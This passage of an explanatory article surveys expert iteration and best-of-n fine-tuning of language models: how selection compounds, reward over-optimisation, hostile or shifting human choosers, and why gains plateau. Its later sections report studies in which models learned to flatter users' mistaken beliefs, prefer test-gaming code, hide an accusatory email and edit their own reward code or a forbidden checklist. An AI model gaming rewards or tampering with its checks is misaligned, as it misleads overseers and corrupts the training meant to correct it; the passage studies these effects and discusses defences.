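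In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) directly tested how small an update can be. They froze a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained only a small set of numbers, which a fixed formula spread across the network. With 13 numbers, taking up 26 bytes, GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. With 120, it reached 95%. Fine-tuning on supplied solutions with the same two update sizes reached only 83% and 84%.

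Their explanation is that reinforcement learning gets very little information, at most k bits from k pass/fail samples, but nearly all of it concerns what makes an answer right. Features unrelated to success vary from sample to sample, so their effects cancel out. A model trained on a supplied solution has no other samples to compare it with, so it has to learn the solution's wording and layout along with its method.

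Expert iteration probably falls between the two. It trains on every token of the kept responses, as ordinary fine-tuning does. But the model wrote those responses itself, and their distribution differs from that of its usual output by at most log₂ n bits per response. Drawing new samples every round also helps the irrelevant features cancel out.

Thirteen numbers can't contain a method for solving word problems, so the model must already have had most of one. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training, and Llama models needed larger updates for the same task. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches the same view from another experiment, in which an adapter (a small set of added weights) with less than 0.5% of a model's parameters matched the accuracy of a version trained with full reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this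 to the base model already having the vocabulary and reasoning patterns it needs.

### What sets the speed

A behaviour that starts out much rarer can need only a few more rounds to become common. Under the compounding rule with n = 4, a top-ranked behaviour that starts at 1% needs about three rounds to reach half of all responses. One that starts at one in 10,000, a hundred times rarer, needs between six and seven, because each round multiplies a low rate by nearly four. In practice, a behaviour that rare may not appear among the samples, in which case selection cannot make it more common.

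The selector's ability to recognise the behaviour has a larger effect. Suppose 1% of responses have some trait, the selector chooses between two candidates, and the model imitates its choices perfectly. After five rounds, the trait reaches 27.5% of responses if the selector always prefers it, 9.9% if it does so 80% of the time, and 1.6% if it does so 55% of the time. After one round, these selectors would give 2.0%, 1.6% and 1.1%, differences that would be hard to detect in a small experiment.

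*Openhagen Worlds* (2026), which tests AI agents on simulated scientific discovery, reports uneven gains from two rounds of expert iteration. After a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its own successful attempts, its success rate on three tasks outside the training set rose from 39.4% to 51.4%. Nearly all of the gain came from one task, finding a counterfeit coin, where successes rose from 24 to 46 out of 72. On another, learning the behaviour of an automaton, the model succeeded 14 times out of 72 (19%) both before and after, so a usable starting rate did not guarantee progress on a task it never trained on. The average gain is also very uncertain because it covers only three tasks.

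### Continuing or starting again

If fine-tuning copied the selected distribution perfectly, it wouldn't matter which model each round started from. It matters when fine-tuning covers only part of the distance. Suppose that it moves every probability half of the way from the model it starts with to the best-of-four distribution of the latest model. The share of C then depends on whether each round continues from the latest model or restarts from the base policy:

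| Rounds | Perfect imitation | Half the distance, continuing | Half the distance, restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 14.9% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 47.4% | 14.0% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 92.4% | 29.6% | 18.0% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.3% | 46.2% |

When training continues, each round adds some of the change that earlier rounds missed. When it restarts, each round moves the model back towards the base policy, and C never gets beyond about 46%. Mixing equal amounts of selected text and fresh text from the base policy has the same effect. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if selected samples make up less than 1/K of the training data in such a mixture, the KL divergence from the base policy stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds follow.

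*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from real models. The researchers pretrained small models from scratch on mathematical text that included three collections of solved problems. Each collection had its own format (a Python function with a fixed name, code between special tags, or ordinary prose), so the researchers could tell which collection a model was imitating in each answer.

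They then trained the models on GSM8K questions, rewarding correct answers regardless of format. Under PPO, a model with 150 million parameters switched almost entirely to the Python format within one pass through the questions. In a related run, the Python format became dominant even though it began at 28% of answers and the tagged code at 62%.

Each round of expert iteration drew 64 solutions per question, kept the distinct correct ones and fine-tuned the base policy on them. The model from each round supplied the samples for the next, but training always restarted from the base. After three rounds and a similar number of training examples, the 150-million-parameter model showed only a mild preference for the Python format. Accuracy was also lower. A model that had seen only the Python collection and general mathematical text reached 60% with PPO but stayed below 45% with expert iteration.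 In models with a billion parameters, two rounds improved accuracy marginally and shifted the output slightly towards prose.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the restarts caused the slow shift, but they did not run a version that continued from round to round. Sampling frequency could also explain the result, because PPO drew new samples for every batch of 64 questions, more than a hundred times in one pass through GSM8K, while expert iteration drew new samples three times in all. Fast early progress is possible without PPO. In the comparison by Xiong and colleagues, RAFT, which continues from the latest model and resamples often, improved faster than GRPO at the start.

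The selector also selected for format only indirectly, through correctness. If answers in one format are right 40% of the time and those in another 20%, a correctness filter doubles the odds of the better format in each round. If the better format started at 30% of answers and the other at 60%, the two would be level after one perfect round. Best-of-four with a selector that ranked answers by format would change the proportions much faster.

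### Teaching a model to ask questions

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) also restarted from the initial model in every round, and two rounds still changed the model's behaviour a great deal. It trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to ask clarifying questions before answering requests such as what wine goes with steak. A larger model played the user, following a detailed description of an invented person. The Mistral model could not see this description, but GPT-4 could, and it wrote an ideal answer for each combination of request and person.

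In each round, the Mistral model held ten conversations of up to three turns for each of 12,500 such pairings. The selector kept the conversation that made the ideal answer most probable according to the initial model. For example, a question about the user's tastes would score well if the reply revealed something that the ideal answer relied on. The researchers then fine-tuned the initial model on the questions in the kept conversations and on the answers that the latest model gave after those conversations. They used different requests and people in alternate rounds.

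After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final answers to the initial model's in 72% of about 300 comparisons, on requests and people that were new to both models. A third round did not improve on this. The trained model also did well with simulated users it had not trained with, though the win rate fell to 65% with one and 62% with another.

Better questions explain only part of the gain. When the initial model wrote the final answers using the trained model's conversations, its win rate against its own original answers peaked at 57%. The rest of the gain seems to come from learning to use what the user said.

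Repetition can quickly push a habit too far. In another variant, Andukuri and colleagues trained the model only on the questions and left out the answers. Its questions continued to make the ideal answer more probable, but its win rate fell from round to round because it was losing the ability to answer and kept asking questions instead. The selector scored the conversation, not the final answer, so nothing in the loop corrected this until the researchers added answers to the training set.

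Several things could explain why behaviour changed faster than in *Echo Chamber*. The selector directly ranked the behaviour the researchers wanted, and they had thousands of selected conversations for each fine-tuning run. The Mistral model had also already learned to follow instructions, so asking a user about their preferences was probably well within its abilities.

### Tone and character

Most of the experiments so far selected for correct or useful answers. *SuperHF*, a 2023 student project at Stanford by Chatain, Mukobi and Fulford, used a reward model to choose among a small model's replies, and their tone changed. At each of 2,000 steps, the small model wrote a batch of replies to one prompt and was trained on the highest-scoring one, with each step continuing from the last. The average reward rose steadily. By the end, the model was closing replies with "Have a great day too :)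 bye for now!" and several more lines of good wishes, even when the question was about paying for things in foreign currencies. Nobody had set out to select for friendly farewells, but the reward model gave higher scores to positive language, and repeated training on the top-scoring replies made it more and more common.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied character much more systematically in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They fine-tuned each Qwen or Llama model on a small set of examples to give it one of seven traits, including sycophancy, mystical bliss, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. They then trained models on their predecessors' output for several cycles, and GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100.

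The first experiments had no selector. Each cycle fine-tuned the initial model on the previous model's unfiltered replies to requests for advice. The compounding rule predicts no change, because any number of best-of-one rounds is equivalent to a single one. Traits mostly stayed level or faded, and with enough data one lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing. In a version that used free-form documents instead of chat replies, a trait grew by 15 points or more in only 12 of 270 runs.

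The exceptions seemed to be accidents of small samples. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers started with 24 examples of the trait and sampled 30 or 40 replies per cycle, but it faded when they started with 26. When they repeated one of the runs in which it had grown ten times with different random choices, it did not grow in any of them. With so few replies, a sample can differ by chance from the model's true distribution, and that difference can make a trait grow or fade.

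Traits grew reliably once training pushed in a consistent direction. Roe and colleagues used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The preferred response always came from the latest model and the other from the initial model, as if users always liked the newest version best. When each cycle continued from the previous model, superstitious optimism and bliss increased over a wide range of settings, in some runs until they became extreme. In many of the runs on optimism, the model's replies became more varied at first, so the early growth did not come from repeating a few stock phrases.

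The preference here depends on which model wrote the response, not on a score, so this isn't best-of-n. DPO also directly makes the rejected response less likely, which expert iteration does only indirectly. But unlike *Echo Chamber*, the experiment includes a comparison that uses the same kind of preference data and restarts from the initial model in every cycle. With these restarts, the traits mostly did not grow. The one exception combined a large dataset per cycle with a constant learning rate, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

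## When the selector prefers the wrong thing

Repeated selection compounds a selector's consistent errors, as it did with SuperHF's friendly farewells. Developers train reward models on a limited number of human judgements, so some consistent error is unavoidable even if nobody tampers with them.

### Why the top candidate tends to be overrated

Suppose that a response's reward is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both vary across the model's responses with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The candidate that comes top usually does so partly because it is good and partly because the selector overrates it. The highest-scoring of four candidates has an average reward of about 1.46, and the highest-scoring of 64 has an average of about 3.3. In both cases, half of that average is quality and half is error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf,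 Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

In this simple model, more selection always improves quality, though by less than the reward suggests. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that when quality and error are normally distributed, the share of the reward that reflects quality is

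variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

In their experiments, however, quality eventually fell as the reward rose, which this model can't explain. They attribute the fall mainly to patterns that a reward model learns from ordinary responses and that can break down among extreme ones. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the reward model will still favour length when answers are already far too long.

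The A/B/C example shows how this plays out over several rounds. Suppose that B really is better than A, but C is worse than both and merely exploits a flaw in the selector, which still ranks it highest. Let the rewards of A, B and C be 0, 1 and 2, and their true qualities 0, 1 and −1. Perfectly imitated rounds of best-of-four then give these averages:

| Rounds | B | C | Average reward | Average true quality |
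|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 30.4% | 3.9% | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 66.6% | 14.9% | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 52.4% | 47.4% | 1.47 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 7.6% | 92.4% | 1.92 | −0.85 |

Four rounds of selection leave the model much worse than it was at the start, although the selector seems to work very well after two rounds and the reward doubles again over the next two.

### The law for best-of-n

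Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, instead of people. It labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. The smaller models then selected among responses from a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, and the gold model scored the responses they selected.

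For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula

true reward = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and the base policy's average true reward is set to zero. The constant α is the rate at which true reward rises at first, and β determines how soon it turns down. The peak is at d = α/2β, where the true reward is α²/4β. At twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates per prompt, and it then correctly predicted their results for up to 60,000.

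β fell steadily as the reward models got larger, so a larger reward model could withstand more selection. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to learn from, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the smaller policy, since it was better to begin with, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

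Under the compounding rule, each round of best-of-four adds about 1.39 nats, so repetition moves a policy along this curve. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are illustrative values, the law gives:

| Rounds of best-of-four | Equivalent n | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 10.09 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 17 million | 15.64 | 0.05 |

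Most of the benefit comes in the first two rounds. Gao and colleagues needed 60,000 candidates per prompt to reach 10 nats, which few developers would pay for. Eight rounds of best-of-four, if imitated perfectly, get there with a total of 32 candidates per prompt. The cost of sampling largely protects users of plain best-of-n from severe over-optimisation, and expert iteration removes that protection.

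The law may not apply exactly to repeated fine-tuning, because Gao and colleagues fitted it to a single selection from a fixed policy. Reinforcement learning followed a different formula, d(α − β log d), and used far more KL divergence for the same change in true reward. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted true reward against the reward model's score. Fine-tuning also moves the model less per round than the compounding rule predicts, which delays both the peak and the decline. Finally, the gold model stands in for human judgement, so the experiment leaves out cases in which people prefer a response that only looks good.

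### How much selection the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how the peak depends on the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true reward, and p is the chance that a given response would be a relevant answer to a given prompt.

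Moving a policy by K nats can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most σ√(2K), however accurate the selector is. The comparisons also limit the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and they contain no information about any other response. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, which is about σ√(2 log 2pM) above average. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), more selection risks over-optimisation and brings no further benefit.

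To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. For their smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, but it fitted the larger reward models less well. The pattern also held when noise reversed a third of the labels.

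Extra data therefore has sharply diminishing returns. Even if every comparison were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the theoretical ceiling by only 37%. For expert iteration, this suggests that a developer needs roughly four times as many comparisons to justify each additional round of best-of-four, since each round adds about log 4 nats. This assumes perfect imitation and a reward model that never gets new data.

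### Stopping early and selecting less sharply

The simplest remedy for over-optimisation is to stop at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues give a condition for finding it. If u is a response's percentile by reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, then at the best n the average over the selected responses of

true reward × (1/n + log u)

is zero. A slight increase in n favours responses above the percentile e^(−1/n), which is the 78th for n = 4, at the expense of those below. At the peak, what the policy gains from the higher group cancels what it loses from the lower one. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this equation using true scores for a sample of responses, which a developer could get from a stronger judge that is too expensive to use throughout.

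They also prove a theorem that true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. If so, a developer who sees it rise and then fall would know that it won't recover. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which seems too broad. Suppose a response D has a probability of one in 10,000, ranks above C and has a true quality of 2. Average true quality is then about 0.5 with 17 candidates, −0.8 with 500 and almost 2 with 50,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem holds if true quality changes direction only once from the lowest-ranked response to the highest. This condition may often be roughly met by a reward model that is reliable on ordinary responses but fails on extreme ones.

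Another way to hedge is to select less sharply, using soft best-of-n with a lower λ, the factor that multiplies the rewards. In a constructed test, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the reward misleading only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also tried reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. In some cases, selecting for higher reward lowered the true reward from the start, so the best choice was not to select at all.

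These tests involved no fine-tuning. Repeated rounds of expert iteration undo some of the hedge because, with many candidates and perfect imitation, t rounds in effect multiply λ by t. A developer who tunes λ for one round and then runs four would be selecting four times too sharply. Dividing λ by four would correct this.

### Fresh judgements

Stopping at the peak prevents further damage but ends the improvement. To go further, the developer needs a selector that is accurate for the responses the model now produces. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues estimate that training k reward models in succession, each covering an equal part of the distance d, raises the final true reward by β × d × log k. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good for the current policy as the original was for the base policy. It also leaves α unchanged, because new data of the same quality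 has just as much random error.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a procedure that combines stopping with fresh judgements. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and a copy of the same model graded them during training. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, stood in for a scarce human expert. Every 50 training steps, Ye and Benton collected about 100 expert judgements. If the expert's scores had clearly dropped, they stopped training, sampled new stories from the current model, and used the expert's written comments on those stories to improve the grader's instructions. They checked this often because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse. In another experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for research projects and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert.

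Ye and Benton express the results as a share of the improvement that came from training directly on the expert's scores:

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original grader, stopping at the peak | 8% | 39% |
| Grader with updated instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on the expert's reasoning | 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

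For stories, updating the grader's instructions helped a lot the first time and very little after that. For research plans, it worked no better than keeping the original grader. Fine-tuning the grader worked much better, but the researchers did this at fixed intervals instead of waiting for over-optimisation. The results are therefore stronger evidence for collecting fresh judgements than for stopping at a precise moment.

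The expert's written comments also mattered. When the grader learned only from the expert's numerical scores, over-optimisation appeared within 200 steps after every update. The experiments used GRPO, with at most two runs per method. The same procedure would fit easily into expert iteration, since judgements could be collected at the end of each round.

### Exploits that carry over to other tasks

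A flawed selector could do wider harm if a model that learned to exploit it also behaved that way on other tasks. In 2024, researchers tested this by running 15 rounds of expert iteration on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote four sets of training tasks in which the highest-scoring answer was not the honest or helpful one. In one set, a person who had missed part of a sequence of events asked about it, and the reward favoured answers that matched the person's mistaken belief. Each round drew five candidates per prompt and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring answers to 100 prompts from each set. The model could reason in a private scratchpad that did not count towards its score.

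The researchers then measured the assistant's behaviour on four kinds of task that it had not trained on. Two offered it human approval or a high reward in return for an unethical action. In the third, it had to choose between a good program that failed one faulty test and a bad program written only to pass the tests. In the fourth, it sorted a person's email, including a message that accused it of serious wrongdoing, and it scored higher if it marked that message to be ignored.

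On average, the model took the exploitative option 2.6 times as often after training as before. The increase ranged from one percentage point on the email task to 19 points on the choice of program. The model's scratchpad reasoning also contained more discussion of what the user believed and how someone would evaluate the answer. The researchers suggest that this reasoning is what carries over, because it earns rewards on all the training tasks and is useful for exploiting new ones. This fits with how fine-tuning reinforces everything in a kept response, including the reasoning.

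The 2.6-fold figure compares the trained model only with the same model before training, so some of the increase could come from fine-tuning in general. A related experiment had a better control, comparing models fine-tuned on exploitative answers written by GPT-4 with models fine-tuned on honest, helpful answers. The models trained on exploitative answers exploited new tasks 1.3 to 2.0 times as often as the best comparison model. The tasks were simple multiple-choice questions, and every prompt in the expert iteration runs had an exploit. In ordinary training, most prompts would reward good answers, which should weaken the effect.

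### From flattery to editing the reward

Some exploits are so rare that a selector would never encounter them in ordinary sampling. Training on a sequence of tasks can make them common enough to appear if the model learns a habit from each task that makes the next exploit more likely. Denison and colleagues found that training on milder exploits could lead a model to tamper with its own reward, and McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) repeated their experiment in *Honesty to Subterfuge*.

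The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on four tasks in sequence and used a fifth only as a test. They ran one round of expert iteration on each training task, always continuing from the latest model, and ended the run if a task produced fewer than ten successful samples. In the first task, the model could earn a high reward by agreeing with a user's philosophical views. In the second, which involved software tools, it could do so by flattery, in the third by falsely marking a checklist as complete, and in the fourth by editing a checklist it had no permission to change. In the fifth, it had access to the code that calculated its reward.

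One experiment compared two ways of producing candidates with the same budget of output text. In the standard version, the model had one attempt at each task. In the other, it saw its reward after a failed attempt, reflected on how to do better and tried again, up to five times. Only the successful attempt went into the training set, and all final tests allowed a single attempt.

When expert iteration included reflection, the trained model edited its reward code in two of three runs, though very rarely. Two of the three runs with standard expert iteration ended early for lack of successful samples, and the model never edited its reward code in the one run that reached the final test. Three runs against one are too few to establish a difference in reward tampering, but the runs that ended early do show that standard sampling often failed to find the later exploits.

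Reflection had a much clearer effect without any fine-tuning. In 10,000 single attempts, the original GPT-4o-mini never edited the forbidden checklist. With repeated attempts and reflection, it did so in 2% of trials, and the rate for other models rose as high as 97%.

Seeing no exploit in 10,000 attempts is also weak reassurance, because the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, one round with four candidates for each of a thousand prompts would produce about one example, and a selector that always preferred the exploit would keep it. If the model imitated the selected responses perfectly, the exploit would become the most common response after six rounds.

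McKee-Reid and colleagues note several limits of their experiment. They trained one small model at a small scale with default settings, and the model could earn a high reward on these tasks only by cheating, whereas a realistic training set would contain mostly honest successes. However, they point out that Denison and colleagues got similar results when they also trained with a preference model that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

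Developers can address this directly by removing exploitative responses before fine-tuning, because expert iteration learns only from the selected responses. They can read a few hundred of these between rounds, which is harder with a method that updates the model continuously. But this works only if they can recognise the exploit.

### Hostile choosers

When members of the public act as the selector, some of them may choose badly on purpose. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick poor outputs on a competitor's platform, so that the competitor trains on them. A fraction φ of the choosers are hostile and follow their own reward r̃, while the rest follow the true reward r. With very many candidates, their analysis implies that one round changes the average of exp(r) by

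(1 − φ) × variance of exp(r) ÷ average exp(r) + φ × covariance of exp(r) and exp(r̃) ÷ average exp(r̃)

If hostile choosers' preferences correlate positively with true reward, as those of ordinary users with unusual tastes often will, both terms are positive and the model still improves. If the correlation is negative, the outcome depends on the sizes of the two terms.

In the A/B/C example, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and hostile choosers whose preferences are exactly reversed, 78% of choosers would have to be hostile to stop the first round from improving the model. Nearly all the candidates are A's at the start, so a hostile chooser can do little harm. After four rounds with only honest choosers have raised C to 84%, 28% is enough to stop further progress, because hostile choosers can now promote the rare bad responses. A test early in training could therefore greatly overestimate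 a platform's resistance to manipulation.

Mixing real data into the training set is a common way to stabilise such loops, but Wei and Zhang show that it is not enough. The minimum average reward they can guarantee falls below the level of the real data when the correlation is negative. They propose attacks but no specific defence, though the formula suggests reducing φ directly, for instance by comparing each person's choices with those of trusted judges and discarding those of people who consistently disagree.

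### Preferences that follow the model

A model's outputs can also change people's preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a loop in which users choose among outputs, the model trains on their choices, and the users' tastes shift slightly towards the model's average output. When the model trains only on selected outputs, any one output can take over completely if it starts with a large enough advantage, and users then come to prefer it. They would then rate the model's outputs highly, so a developer would need a fixed standard, such as judgements collected before training, to notice the change.

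In an experiment with an image generator, the simulated users began with a preference for aeroplanes, and aeroplanes rose from about 10% of images to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users began with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate in the same way. This shows that the starting preference determines the outcome, but it gives little evidence about the effect of changing tastes. Preferences moved by only 1% of the remaining distance per round, or about 18% of the full distance over the whole experiment, and one category would also have come to dominate if preferences had been fixed.

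The remedy is to add reference data, a fixed collection of examples, in every round. When 90% of each training set came from a balanced collection of real images, all ten kinds of object stayed close to their original shares, whichever preference the users began with. However, this much reference data also keeps the model from learning much from its users.

Wei and colleagues therefore looked for a cheaper mixture that would keep four rare kinds of image at 8% or more each. All four fell short when a balanced collection made up half of the training set. A collection weighted towards the rare kinds met the target when it made up only a third, at a slightly higher cost, but this approach requires the developer to decide in advance which kinds to protect.

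### Reward models that learn from the policy

The standard fix for an outdated selector is to retrain the reward model on the latest responses, as Meta did for Llama 2-Chat. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this can create a new problem, because the policy writes the responses on which the reward model trains, and so its current behaviour affects its future rewards. If the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates, the next reward model trains mostly on such responses and may overrate them as much or more. They call this *alignment collapse*. In their small simulations, it was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, and a larger reward model often made ordinary retraining work much better.

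Their remedy adds a correction to each candidate's reward during selection. In its simplest form, the correction is

−(reward − true quality) × (sensitivity)²

where sensitivity measures how strongly the response's reward depends on the reward model's weights. Responses that the reward model overrates lose the most when training on them would also change the reward model a lot. Since true quality is usually unknown, a practical version looks at how retraining changed the reward. If a response's reward fell after the last update, the reward model was probably overrating it, and the correction lowers its reward further.

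Gauthier and colleagues tested this on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 500 steps of best-of-eight rejection-sampling fine-tuning, retraining the reward model along the way. Another model then judged the trained models' answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The practical version beat ordinary retraining on 242 questions, lost on 201 and tied on 374. A version that consulted the source of the preference labels during selection won on 440 and lost on 256, but a developer who could do that would have less need of a reward model.

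These comparisons don't include the original model, so they don't show that ordinary retraining made the language model worse. The reward model also had very limited capacity, since the researchers trained only its final layer, and their simulations suggest that this makes collapse more likely. Meta's experience and the results of Ye and Benton still favour retraining the selector as the policy changes. The risk that Gauthier and colleagues describe is a reason to use a reward model with enough capacity and to check it against judgements that don't depend on the policy's output.

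## Saturation: why the gains stop

Over-optimisation can't be the only thing that ends progress, because gains also stop when the selector is a reliable answer key.

### Three causes of a plateau

One cause is that the candidates stop differing in reward. The gain from a round depends on how much rewards vary, and with a pass/fail selector it is easy to work out how often they vary at all. If a sample passes with probability s, the chance that n candidates include both a pass and a failure is

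1 − sⁿ − (1 − s)ⁿ

With four candidates, the chance of getting both passes and failures is 88% for a prompt the model gets right half of the time, 19% for one it gets right 95% of the time, and 8% for one it gets right 2% of the time. When all four candidates pass, fine-tuning on them mostly trains the model to do what it already does. If the selector measures the right thing, this kind of saturation means the training has worked.

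Gains also stop when the selector can't tell good responses from better ones. The candidates still differ in quality, but their rewards are equal or differ only by chance. In the earlier example, a check accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and the model starts out right 10% of the time. If the model perfectly imitates the accepted responses, it is right 67% of the time after one round. A second round raises this to 97% if the check makes its mistakes at random. If the check makes the same mistakes every time, every response now passes and the model stays at 67%.

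Finally, the wanted response may never appear among the candidates. Suppose it has a probability of one in a million, and a developer samples 16 candidates for each of 10,000 prompts. The expected number of sightings is

10,000 × 16 × 0.000001 = 0.16

The response therefore has about an 85% chance of not appearing at all. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take about three million samples, or 300 per prompt. A response with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about 16 times in the same round, which gives the developer examples to select. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the response would suit any of the 10,000 prompts. If it solves only one, the developer needs about three million samples for that prompt alone.

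A developer can usually find out which cause is limiting the gains. If nearly every candidate passes, the developer can have a stricter judge score a sample of them. Large differences in those scores would suggest that the selector is the limit. If hundreds of samples for a prompt all fail, the limit is the responses the model generates, and a better selector won't help with that prompt.

### Sharpening and coverage

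Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) formalise the sampling problem in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They study models that improve without outside feedback by selecting among their own responses. They argue that this can help because recognising a good response is often easier than producing one. Selection and fine-tuning can therefore move probability towards responses that the model already scores highly but seldom writes, which they call *sharpening*.

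In the proofs, the model's score for a response is the logarithm of the response's own probability. Selecting by this score can help because a model can easily miss its most probable response. Suppose it begins 55% of its answers with word A and 45% with word B. Two endings are equally likely after A, and only one is possible after B. A program that always takes the most probable next word will start with A and produce an answer with a probability of 27.5%, although the answer that starts with B has a probability of 45%. Sampling several answers and keeping the most probable one would usually find the B answer.

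In tests on seven models and six tasks, 24 of the 42 model-task combinations gave better results when the most probable of 50 samples was kept than when the most probable token was taken at every step. Selecting responses by the model's own probabilities is evidently sometimes useful but unreliable.

Sharpening also requires the base policy to *cover* the best responses, which means giving them enough probability to appear in a feasible number of samples. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

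C = average over prompts x of 1 ÷ p(y*(x) | x)

Here p is the base policy and y*(x) is the response that the selector ranks highest for prompt x. It takes an average of one divided by a response's probability draws to see that response, and C is the average of this number over prompts. If the best response has a probability of 10% for half of the prompts and 0.1% for the other half, C is 505, and 500 of that comes from the harder half.

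In the worst case, any method that learns only by sampling the base policy and scoring the samples provably needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to C. Fine-tuning on best-of-n samples comes close to this minimum. To succeed on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it needs about C/ε candidates per prompt, times a logarithmic factor, because C is the average wait and so at most a fraction ε of prompts can have a wait longer than C/ε. With C at 505 and ε at 10%, C/ε is about 5,000, far more than the easier prompts need. A version that adapts the number of candidates to each prompt needs fewer samples overall.

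The condition is very hard to meet if it applies to one exact wording. If the most probable token has at most a 90% probability at each of 100 steps, the most probable complete response has at most a 0.003% probability, so C is more than 37,000. Developers rarely need one exact wording, and Huang and colleagues also give looser versions of the condition that allow near-best responses.

Their best-of-n result covers a single round from a fixed base policy. Repeating the process can relax the condition when the reward is graded, because each round only has to sample something better than the model's current average. In the earlier egg-boiling example, four rounds of keeping the shortest of four answers brought the median length down to 37 words, although only about 0.3% of the original answers were that short. A pass/fail check, such as a proof checker, can't guide the model towards its first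 success in this way, because it rejects an almost valid proof just as it rejects gibberish.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse repeated rounds of training in which the reward is again the model's own log-probabilities, but the update method is based on DPO. They prove that one round can fail when the starting model has poor coverage, but that the starting model's influence shrinks exponentially with further rounds. The proof assumes that the model's top response always has at least some minimum probability, even before the first round, which excludes the worst cases of poor coverage. The top response is the one to which the current model assigns the highest probability, so the result guarantees growing confidence but not correctness.

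Reinforcement learning can avoid the dependence on C if it explores deliberately. Huang and colleagues prove this for an algorithm that gives the model a bonus for exploring. It works when trying some responses gives information about others, and when the best response is more probable than the runner-up by a clear margin. Best-of-n doesn't need such a margin, since it picks the better of two nearly equal responses whenever it has sampled both. But it has no exploration bonus, so it depends on what the policy produces.

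### Plateaus after a few rounds

When Singh and colleagues tested ReST-EM, most of the gain came in the first round. On MATH, test accuracy improved only slightly after that, and on APPS, a set of coding problems, it fell in the second round. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising at a steady rate, but the improvement no longer carried over to new problems. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would also explain why the results were worse on APPS, with 2,342 training problems, than on MATH, with 7,500. Overfitting is a different problem from the three causes above, and more training prompts would probably help with it.

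They also compared repeated rounds with one large round. Fine-tuning once on three times as many solutions per problem gave 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. Repetition seems to have helped, but the differences are small. In another test, training on 4,000 questions gave a slightly worse result than training on 2,000, which suggests that chance alone can produce small differences.

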